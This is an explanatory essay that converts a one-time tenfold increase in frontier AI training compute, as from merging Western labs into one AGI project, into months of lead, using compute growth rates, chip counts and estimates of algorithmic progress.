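# How many years of progress a one-time tenfold jump in training compute buys

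## What a tenfold step is and what "years of progress" means

AI developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. The amount of computation used in training strongly affects how capable a model is. Several companies now train such models separately, each with its own chips, and some people have proposed merging these efforts. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) its top recommendation to Congress. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the arguments for and against combining all Western AGI work into a single project.

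A merged programme would have more chips than any member had alone, so it could train a bigger model than anyone would otherwise have trained by that date. People usually express this gain as a lead in time, and the usual figure for a training run ten times bigger is about eighteen months.

### What a training run is

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Its average error is called its loss, so a lower loss means better predictions. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely.

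Researchers count all this work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Outsiders often have to rebuild the total from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning.

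OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick) for 90 to 165 days. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and 30 per cent utilisation, the total is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end of every input gives about 5 × 10^25, and the high end gives about 5 × 10^26. The inputs are unlikely to all be off in the same direction, but an outsider's uncertainty about one finished run can be about as wide as a tenfold step. For scale, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around 4 × 10^26.

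Developers keep enlarging their training runs because larger runs have kept producing better models. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an early survey of training compute, observed that within many fields more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, though it added that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. Epoch AI later credited greater scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, as developers ran more chips in parallel, trained for longer and bought better chips.

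### The step itself

The baseline, C(t), is the training compute of the largest run that would finish at date t if nobody merged anything. A tenfold step at date T means that the largest run finishing at T uses 10 × C(T) instead of C(T). Because the comparison is between two runs at the same date, a largest run in 2027 that is ten times bigger than the largest run of 2025 is not by itself a tenfold step, since ordinary growth might have produced it.

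Nobody can observe the baseline after a merger, and the record from before a merger is also sparse. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

C(t) refers to the final training run, the one that produces the model a company releases. Before that run, a developer uses compute for small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, rehearsing the big run and training models it never releases. This earlier work accounts for most of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went on the final runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The final runs' share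 of actual operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Compute for the final training run and compute for all research can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So the statement that a developer "has ten times the compute" is ambiguous. If only the final run grows tenfold, the developer gets one much bigger model. If all research compute grows tenfold, the developer can also run ten times as many experiments, which is how researchers find better methods. A tenfold step, as defined, concerns only the final run. Research compute may rise by a smaller factor or not at all.

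Even for the final run, it is not always clear which compute to count. For example, Epoch AI leaves open whether a smaller model's training compute should include that of a large model that generated its training data.

### Where ten times could come from

The obvious source is other developers' chips. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of December 2025. They cover the chips, owned or rented, that each developer used for research, training and serving customers.

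| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.13 million, which is 3.5 times OpenAI's figure. The evidence for them varies in quality. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the OpenAI estimate starts from electrical capacity that the company disclosed, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same answer. The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, guessed at Anthropic's capacity. For Google and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of the parent company's chip stock its AI lab gets.

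The pooling factor is less uncertain than the individual numbers. Moving any one developer to either end of its interval, with the other four at their medians, keeps the factor between about 2.8 and 3.9. Merging five developers can give at most five times the compute of the largest, and only if all five are equal. In mid-2025, Berg and Ho estimated a factor of four to five for a merged American project. The factor shrinks if the leaders pull further ahead of the rest, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's chips.

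Pooling the five labs' chips falls well short of a tenfold increase. Chips outside these labs run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold. Using all the operating chips would provide only 9.2 times what OpenAI used, so a programme could not quite reach a tenfold step through chips alone.

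The rest has to come from giving the final run a larger share of the programme's compute. The next table shows how much larger that share must be. Its last column starts from OpenAI's 9.6 per cent and assumes that the split between research and serving customers does not change.

| Compute in the programme | Multiple of the largest lab | Needed rise in the final run's share | Resulting share of R&D compute |
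|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lab alone (1.74 million) | 1 | 10 times | 96% |
| Five labs (6.13 million) | 3.5 | 2.8 times | 27% |
| Five labs and half of the rest (11.1 million) | 6.3 | 1.6 times | 15% |
| All operating AI chips (16 million) | 9.2 | 1.1 times | 10% |

These figures are rough. The 9.6 per cent dates from 2024, while the chip counts are from the end of 2025. The percentage also covers every model OpenAI released in the period, so the largest run took less. Even so, a single lab could manage a tenfold step only by giving up nearly all its experiments, whereas five labs together would need to go only a little beyond what MiniMax already did.

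The simplest way to get a tenfold step is therefore to combine 3.5 times from pooling with three times from a larger share, which multiply to about ten. The final run would take about 29 per cent of R&D compute, up from 9.6, and the share left for everything else would fall from 90 per cent to 71. Since the programme is 3.5 times the size of the largest lab, it would still have about 2.8 times as much compute for experiments as that lab had alone. That looks like enough, particularly if the five labs had been running many of the same experiments in secret from one another. A programme could also move chips from serving customers to research. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and half to serving users, so closing the products would nearly double the compute available for research but lose the revenue.

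This assumes that the pooled chips can all be used for a single run. But they sit in many data centres, and Epoch AI lists high-bandwidth links between distant sites among the things the very largest future runs would need.

A merger might also lose some of the gain. Forethought accepts that pooling Western compute would speed up AGI development, all else equal, but expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. It also thinks China might try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. These drawbacks matter when deciding whether to merge, but the simplest way to estimate the size of the step is to assume the programme gets its tenfold run and ask how much progress that run would bring.

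### Three things people mean by "years"

The lead is how long the baseline takes to reach the level that the step reaches now. People use "level" to mean at least three different things.

*Years of compute growth.* The lead is the time L for which C(T + L) = 10 × C(T), which is how long the baseline's largest run would take to grow tenfold without the jump. This doesn't measure how good the models are. Berg and Ho use this unit when they write that merging American compute, even without much other help, would likely move scaling forward by "about a year".

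The lead can also be measured in *years of effective-compute growth*. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from methods that get a better model out of the same compute, E(t) = A(t) × C(t). The lead L is then the time the baseline takes to increase its effective compute tenfold after date T, so that E(T + L) = 10 × E(T). The merged programme uses the methods of date T, so its tenfold step in training compute also multiplies E by ten. The baseline makes up that step sooner in E than in C, because A is growing too. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* counts a normal year of "overall AI progress" as about a fifteenfold rise in effective compute. At that pace the baseline makes up a tenfold step in about ten months.

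On a capability measure, the lead is the time the baseline needs to match the bigger model's score on some test or index. Unlike the compute-based measures, this depends on how many points a tenfold run adds and how fast the baseline gains points anyway. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite score, the best result has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. Suppose a tenfold run added 7 points. That would be six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower. A different test could give a different lead.

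Counting years of progress by compute growth can give a very different result from counting them by capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so by the first measure it went backwards. Yet Epoch AI judges GPT-5 better at many useful tasks, including coding, because new methods in the later stages of training more than made up for the reduced pretraining.

The eighteen-month answer is in years of compute growth. A baseline that grows about fivefold a year takes a little under a year and a half to grow tenfold, and people round the result up. The arithmetic is fine, but in conversation people tend to take the figure to mean that the merged programme's model would be as capable as the best model the separate companies would have had eighteen months later. Many also take it as a one-off lead that leaves the later speed of progress unchanged, though a merger that enlarges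 research compute as well might bring a lasting acceleration. The claim to test is the one about capability, that a model trained at date T with ten times the baseline's compute would match what the baseline would produce a year and a half after T.

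## Converting the step into years of compute growth

Turning a tenfold step into a number of years takes one input: how fast the largest training run grows on the baseline. Call the yearly growth factor g. If g is 5, the baseline's largest run gets five times bigger every year (5x a year for short), and at a time L after the step it has reached

C(T + L) = C(T) × g^L

The lead is the value of L at which this equals 10 × C(T). Dividing both sides by C(T) leaves g^L = 10, and taking logarithms gives

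L = log(10) / log(g)

with L in years. C(T) has dropped out, so nobody needs to know how big the largest run is. That helps, because outsiders can easily be wrong about a single run by a factor of several.

| Growth of the largest run | Time to double | Worth of a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 4x a year | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 4.5x a year | 5.5 months | 18 months |
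| 5x a year | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 6x a year | 4.6 months | 15 months |

The usual estimate that a tenfold jump equals eighteen months of compute growth fits a rate of 4.5x a year, the middle of the 4x to 5x range that Epoch AI recommended in 2024.

The tenfold model is the same in every row. The rows differ only in how long the separate companies would need to build a run that big, so a large number of years can come entirely from slow growth in their runs. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023. In the extreme case where companies froze their budgets and their runs grew only at that rate, a tenfold step would be worth almost six years, though the merged programme would have built the same model.

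The lead is also more sensitive to g when growth is slow. Raising g from 5 to 6 shortens the lead by less than two months, while lowering g from 3 to 2.5 lengthens it by five months.

The g in the formula should be the growth rate after T, while the baseline is catching up, but every measured value comes from before T. If growth changes along the way, the lead is the time it takes for log(g), added up year by year, to reach log(10). For example, if the baseline grows 5x in the first year after the step and 2.5x a year from then on, the first year covers about 70 per cent of the distance and the rest takes another nine months. The lead is then 21 months, instead of the 17 months that constant 5x growth would give.

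### How Epoch AI measured the growth rate

Companies rarely publish how many FLOP a training run used, so the growth rate depends on estimates for individual models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to make them.

The preferred way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. For a language model, the total is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data × the number of passes over that data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work backwards through the model and correct it.

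If a developer hasn't disclosed enough for that, the next option is to work from the hardware, as in the GPT-4.5 estimate.

As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that would explain the model's scores. These estimates already assume a link between compute and capability, so Epoch AI tells researchers to leave them out of any study of that link.

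Each estimate in the database has a label showing its margin of error, intended as a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" a factor of 10, and "Speculative" a factor of 31. GPT-4 is labelled "Speculative" because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the training run's length and hardware.

Errors this large affect the estimated growth rate less than one would expect. Suppose a line is drawn from one old model to one new model six years later, with a true slope of 5x a year. If the newer estimate is off by a factor of 3, the slope comes out between 4.2x and 6x, and the lead between 15 and 19 months. If it is off by a factor of 10, the lead comes out between 14 and 23 months. With dozens of models on the line, independent errors mostly cancel, but shared errors remain. For example, systematically underestimating the newest closed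 models would make growth look slower than it was.

Epoch AI had three times as many estimates of training compute for its 2024 study as for its previous analysis two years earlier. It studied several groups of models, including "notable" models, which had more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or many users, and "frontier" models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each group, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date and checked whether a line with a bend fitted better. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the resulting growth rates.

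| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Worth of a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 20 months (18–21) |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 17 months (16–17) |
| Frontier models, after a slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 19 months (17–22) |
| The same, including two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) | 23 months (20–27) |
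| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) | 12 months (11–14) |
| Ten largest language models, after a slowdown | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) | 17 months (14–24) |

Different rows of this table support a lead of one year or of two, so the choice of row needs an argument. The baseline C(t) is the largest run at each date, which rules out the notable models as a group, since most of them are far from the largest. The 9.5x for language models is also a poor guide, because they started small and grew quickly until, around the launch of GPT-3 in 2020, they were as big as anything in the field. A company that already trains the largest models has no such gap to close.

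The frontier rows come closest to what the formula needs, but they depend on a judgement about past growth. Epoch AI found strong evidence that frontier growth slowed around 2018. Its tentative explanation is that developers had been running small experiments relative to the computers available, so they could grow quickly by using more of the existing hardware. Past about 10^22 FLOP, they had to build dedicated clusters. If so, the slower rate since 2018 is the relevant one. But the size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes earlier growth look faster and later growth slower. Epoch AI left them out, which seems right for a question about language models, and says its reading of the slowdown isn't robust.

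Epoch AI settled on growth of 4x to 5x a year. As a check, it extrapolated from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. At 4x a year, the largest run would have reached 1 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and at 5x, 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. The same extrapolation to December 2023 gives 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, against an estimate of 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. The rate therefore describes the period well, but this is a weak test of forecasting because the rate came from data that included those two models. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have estimated growth of 3.2x a year from the notable models and 6.9x from the frontier ones, so a forecaster in 2020 would have equated a tenfold step with anywhere from 14 to 24 months of growth.

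Epoch AI's dashboard still listed training compute growth of 5x a year in November 2026. A summary of its findings gives an interval of 4x to 6x a year around that number. At those rates, a tenfold jump is a lead of 15 to 20 months.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run for frontier models since 2018.

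| Component | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in the run | 1.69x (1.50–1.91) | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x (1.37–1.71) | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x (1.36–1.48) | 27% |

The shares use logarithms because the components multiply. The three rates multiply to about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI gets by fitting total compute directly. The gap exists because Epoch AI doesn't know all three quantities for every model. For the models where it does, the product grows 4.3x a year. Developers may also have been using their chips a little more efficiently. Utilisation rose about 1.1x a year across the 22 models with estimates, but the researchers thought that sample was too small to include.

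Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by the annual 1.49x improvement in compute per dollar gives about 5.2x, close to the measured growth in compute. The baseline therefore depends heavily on whether companies keep more than tripling their spending on their largest runs each year.

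Nearly all of the tenfold step has to come from using more chips. The merged programme trains at the same date as the baseline, so it has the same generation of chips to choose from, and it could train for longer only by starting earlier or finishing later. The number of chips on the baseline grows by only 1.69x a year, so it would take more than four years to increase tenfold. By that measure, the step is much bigger than 17 months suggests.

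### Why growth may be slower than 5x

The 5x figure describes the years since 2020, but a merger would happen in 2027 or later. Data on closed models is also thin after early 2025. In about September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of findings still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If no company had trained anything larger by then, growth since GPT-3 would have averaged about 3.2x a year, and a tenfold step would be worth two years.

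That reading is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates runs that companies keep secret, but those estimates are rough, and it may have missed some larger runs. Grok 3 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and growth of 4x to 5x a year from there would put the largest run in November 2026 at 4 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The hardware for a run that large exists. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A 100-day run on all of it, at 30 per cent utilisation and 8-bit precision, would use about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. One run probably wouldn't get all of those chips, because Epoch AI lists three users for the site (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools). The trend could therefore have continued, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

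The second problem is the length of the runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making sense. The reason is that a run is largely stuck with the methods its developers had when they started it. Suppose better algorithms are worth 3x a year and better chips for the money 1.35x a year, which are Epoch AI's inputs. Together they make a day of training 4.05 times more valuable for each year that the developer waits. For a fixed finishing date, a run of D years must start D years earlier, so its value is proportional to

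D × 4.05^(−D)

A training run that must finish by a given date gets the most compute when its length D is 1 / ln(4.05) years, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. A twelve-month run gets no more compute than a six-month run. Epoch AI's interval for the best length is 6 to 14 months. On its trend, frontier runs reach the best length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

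Once runs stop getting longer, training compute loses a growth factor of 1.4x a year, which cuts its growth from 5x to about 3.6x a year and makes a tenfold step worth 22 months. Developers could make up for the loss by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites, but the recent pace of construction doesn't suggest they are on course to do so. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 for longer runs gives 4.6x, very close to the measured growth of training compute. If the largest run keeps pace with the largest site without getting longer, its compute would grow 3.3x a year, and the step would be worth 23 months.

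The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, a rate at which a tenfold step would be worth 30 months. Growth was roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, though it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips. Total capacity in use grew 2.6x over a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which would make the step worth 29 months.

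For the next few years 30 months is probably too long, because the leading companies have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected about another fourfold increase in 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't exceed 100 per cent. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together hold 20 per cent of the world's computing power and grow 4x a year. If the world grows 3x a year, they hold about 80 per cent within five years. If it grows 2.5x, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years. Long before that, they would have to slow down or the world would have to build faster. Epoch AI estimates that for 4x growth to continue past that point, investment would have to more than double every year, from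 perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A developer can also give its largest run a larger share of its own compute, so the run's compute can grow faster than the company's total for a while, but this also has a limit. For a step in 2027, a baseline of 3x to 4x a year looks easier to defend than 5x, and it makes the step worth 20 to 25 months. A step in 2026, when training runs are still getting longer and the leading companies are still gaining share, would be worth closer to 17 to 20 months.

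### A worked case: the US national project

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, "around 2 years ahead of schedule". Their estimate is the most detailed public attempt to express a merger's gain in years, and redoing it shows how much the result depends on the baseline.

Berg and Ho estimate the size of the run in two ways. The first assumes three years of spending at the Apollo programme's peak share of US output, 0.8 per cent, which is about $244 billion a year at today's scale. They assume that 80 per cent goes to hardware and that chip performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year. A 100-day run at 40 per cent utilisation, in 8-bit arithmetic, then comes to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumes that the project gets most of the chips,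 or about 27 million H100-equivalents. They calculate that these would perform around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At the 40 per cent utilisation used in the first estimate, the same chips would perform 1.9 × 10^29, almost exactly the headline figure.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP uses 500 times the training compute of Grok 3, the largest model at the time. Most of that increase is growth that the separate companies would have produced anyway by the end of 2027. The table's baseline starts from Grok 3 in February 2025.

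| Baseline growth | Baseline's largest run, end of 2027 | Project's run as a multiple of it | Baseline reaches 2 × 10^29 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 4.9 | end of 2028 | 12 months |
| 4x a year | 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 9.4 | August 2029 | 19 months |
| 2.5x a year | 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 36 | late 2031 | 47 months |

Against a baseline of 4x a year, the project is almost exactly a tenfold step, and its lead is close to the 20 months in the first table. Against 5x, it is only a fivefold step. In this case g affects the lead in two ways, since it sets both how far ahead the project is at the end of 2027 and how quickly the baseline closes the gap.

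Berg and Ho don't show how they got two years. They compare the project with an earlier Epoch AI analysis, which found that training compute could probably keep growing 4x a year until 2030 and reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Extrapolating at 4x from Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models at the time of that analysis, gives 2 × 10^29 FLOP in December 2029, 23 months after the project's finishing date. Starting from Grok 3 instead shortens this lead by about four months, because Grok 3 was already ahead of the 4x trend. Assuming 5x growth shortens it by another seven. The lead also depends on the size of the run. Berg and Ho's lower figure of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP gives 8 months against 5x growth, and their higher one gives 23 months against 4x.

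Most of this lead depends on the government spending heavily or commandeering most of the country's chips. Berg and Ho estimate that the merger alone would multiply training compute by only four to five, if the final run keeps the same share of the total. A step of size k is worth log(k) / log(g) years, so their multiple is worth 10 to 12 months at 5x a year and 12 to 14 months at 4x, in line with their "about a year". Newer estimates of the five leading labs' chips put the multiple at about 3.5, which shortens the lead to 9 to 11 months.

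A total of 27 million chips no longer looks extravagant, since about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and growth of 2.5x a year would bring that to 100 million by the end of 2027. Using 27 million in one run would be harder, because that is 18 times the capacity of Colossus 2. The largest site that Epoch AI expects to be running at the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million, and the ten largest American sites on its list would together have about 17 million. A run of the size Berg and Ho describe would need all ten of those sites and many smaller ones, linked across the country. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI judged that links between data centres could support runs of this size if they keep improving on trend, so distance alone doesn't rule the project out.

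Electricity looks harder to secure than Berg and Ho suggest. They put the project's demand at 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that American companies planned to install in 2027. But they scale the chips' power draw down by the 40 per cent utilisation, and chips in a training run draw most of their rated power even when they reach only 40 per cent of their peak speed. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the project's 27 million H100-equivalents would need 29 gigawatts, or about 15 if its chips were twice as efficient, as they would be by 2027 at the 40 per cent annual improvement Berg and Ho use. If the extra power took another six months to arrive, the baseline would keep growing, and the 12-month lead at 5x a year would shrink to six.

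## Allowing for better algorithms

The separate companies could match the merged programme's model before their training runs were as large, because they would also find better ways to train, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

One such improvement changed how developers split a fixed amount of compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, and they used this recipe to train a model called Chinchilla. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that switching to the Chinchilla recipe cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

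### The combined formula

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better methods, so it puts bigger runs and better methods on one scale. If we count that gain from date T, the merged programme's run has an effective compute of 10 × C(T).

After L years the baseline's largest run has grown by a factor of g^L. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, a run of any given size is also worth a^L times as much as it was at T. The baseline's effective compute is then

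E(T + L) = C(T) × g^L × a^L

and it matches the programme's when (g × a)^L = 10, which gives

L = log(10) / log(g × a)

With g = 4.5 and a = 3, effective compute grows 13.5x a year and the lead is 10.6 months. By then the baseline's largest run is 3.8 times bigger than it was at T and the methods are 2.6 times more efficient, so its effective compute is ten times higher. With a = 6 the lead is 8.4 months.

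| Growth of the largest run | No algorithmic progress | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 25 months | 15 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 4x a year | 20 months | 13 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 4.5x a year | 18 months | 13 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 5x a year | 17 months | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |

The choice of g matters less when algorithms also improve. Slowing the baseline from 5x to 3x a year adds eight months to the lead without algorithmic progress, but less than two and a half months with a = 3. The combined lead is the compute-only lead multiplied by compute's share of the growth in effective compute, log(g) / log(g × a). For g = 4.5 and a = 3, that share is 58 per cent, so the lead shrinks from 18.4 months to 10.6.

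The formula estimates how much earlier a capability arrives, assuming that methods improve at the same pace with or without the merger, though more compute for experiments might change that pace. After eighteen months, the separate companies would have a run of the same size and, at a = 3, methods about five times more efficient. Their model would be well ahead of the one the programme trained at T, so eighteen months overstates the programme's lead in capability.

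### How researchers estimate a

Researchers can't observe a directly, so they infer it from how much compute models of different ages needed for the same result. Ho and colleagues collected test results for more than 400 language models, of which 231 came with all the information they needed. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an old collection used mostly for newspaper English. They then fitted a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and let both inputs count for more with each passing year. A model with N parameters, published in year Y, counts as having

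N_eff = N × exp(α′ × (Y − Y₀))

parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is the rate of improvement. Training data gets the same treatment with its own rate. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x. The paper also tests about 90 versions of its formula on models held out of the fit. Pooling the ten that predicted best gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

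This is the standard estimate, and it measures past progress. The data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so they miss the gains from reinforcement learning that made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and bigger runs at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Extrapolated across 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a compute saving of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues note that their data don't directly show a saving that large.

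A later approach starts from what models can do, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use the time horizon, which the AI evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. They estimate how much time horizons grow when only compute grows, subtract that from the growth METR observed, and attribute the rest to methods. The result is 3.5x a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9x to 37x. The interval is wide partly because the calculation divides by the effect of compute, which they could estimate from only two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

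Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do something similar with a broader measure of capability. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this model, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that the same developer trained with the same recipe. The estimate of Δb, the yearly rise in b, comes from tracking the most capable models over time. Raising b by Δb has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(Δb / k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, a is about 6x a year.

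Because k sits inside an exponential, small errors in it become large errors in a. The three usable model families gave k = 0.18 (the original LLaMA), 0.20 (Llama 2) and 0.12 (Llama 3.1). Calculating the yearly rise in b separately for each value gives a = 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full range of uncertainty is 1x to 50x. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the Llama 3 models all trained on the same text whatever their size, so the extra compute went entirely into parameters. A developer who also added text would probably have gained more from the compute, which would mean a higher k and a lower a, so 6x may be too high.

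The newest estimate comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four existing measurements into a rate of about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of better chips. That weighting suits Tadepalli's question, which is how cheaply AI systems could do research, better than it suits this one. The other half covers training, and one of its three measurements comes from image recognition.

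| Estimate | What it measures | Algorithmic progress per year | Lead at g = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2.7x (1.8–6.3) | 11 months (8–13) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time-horizon growth that compute doesn't explain | 3.5x (1.9–37) | 10 months (5–13) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability growth that compute doesn't explain | 6x (1–50) | 8 months (5–18) |
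| Tadepalli | Pool of four measurements | 2.5x (1.5–7.5) | 11 months (8–14) |

The central estimates of a differ by more than a factor of two, but the resulting leads differ by only about three months because the formula uses the logarithm of a. The 2025 benchmark study's interval is wide enough that the lead could be anywhere from five months to the full eighteen.

### Why catch-up progress is faster

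The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, gives far higher rates of 16x to 60x a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Those rates would cut the lead to between 5 and 6.5 months.

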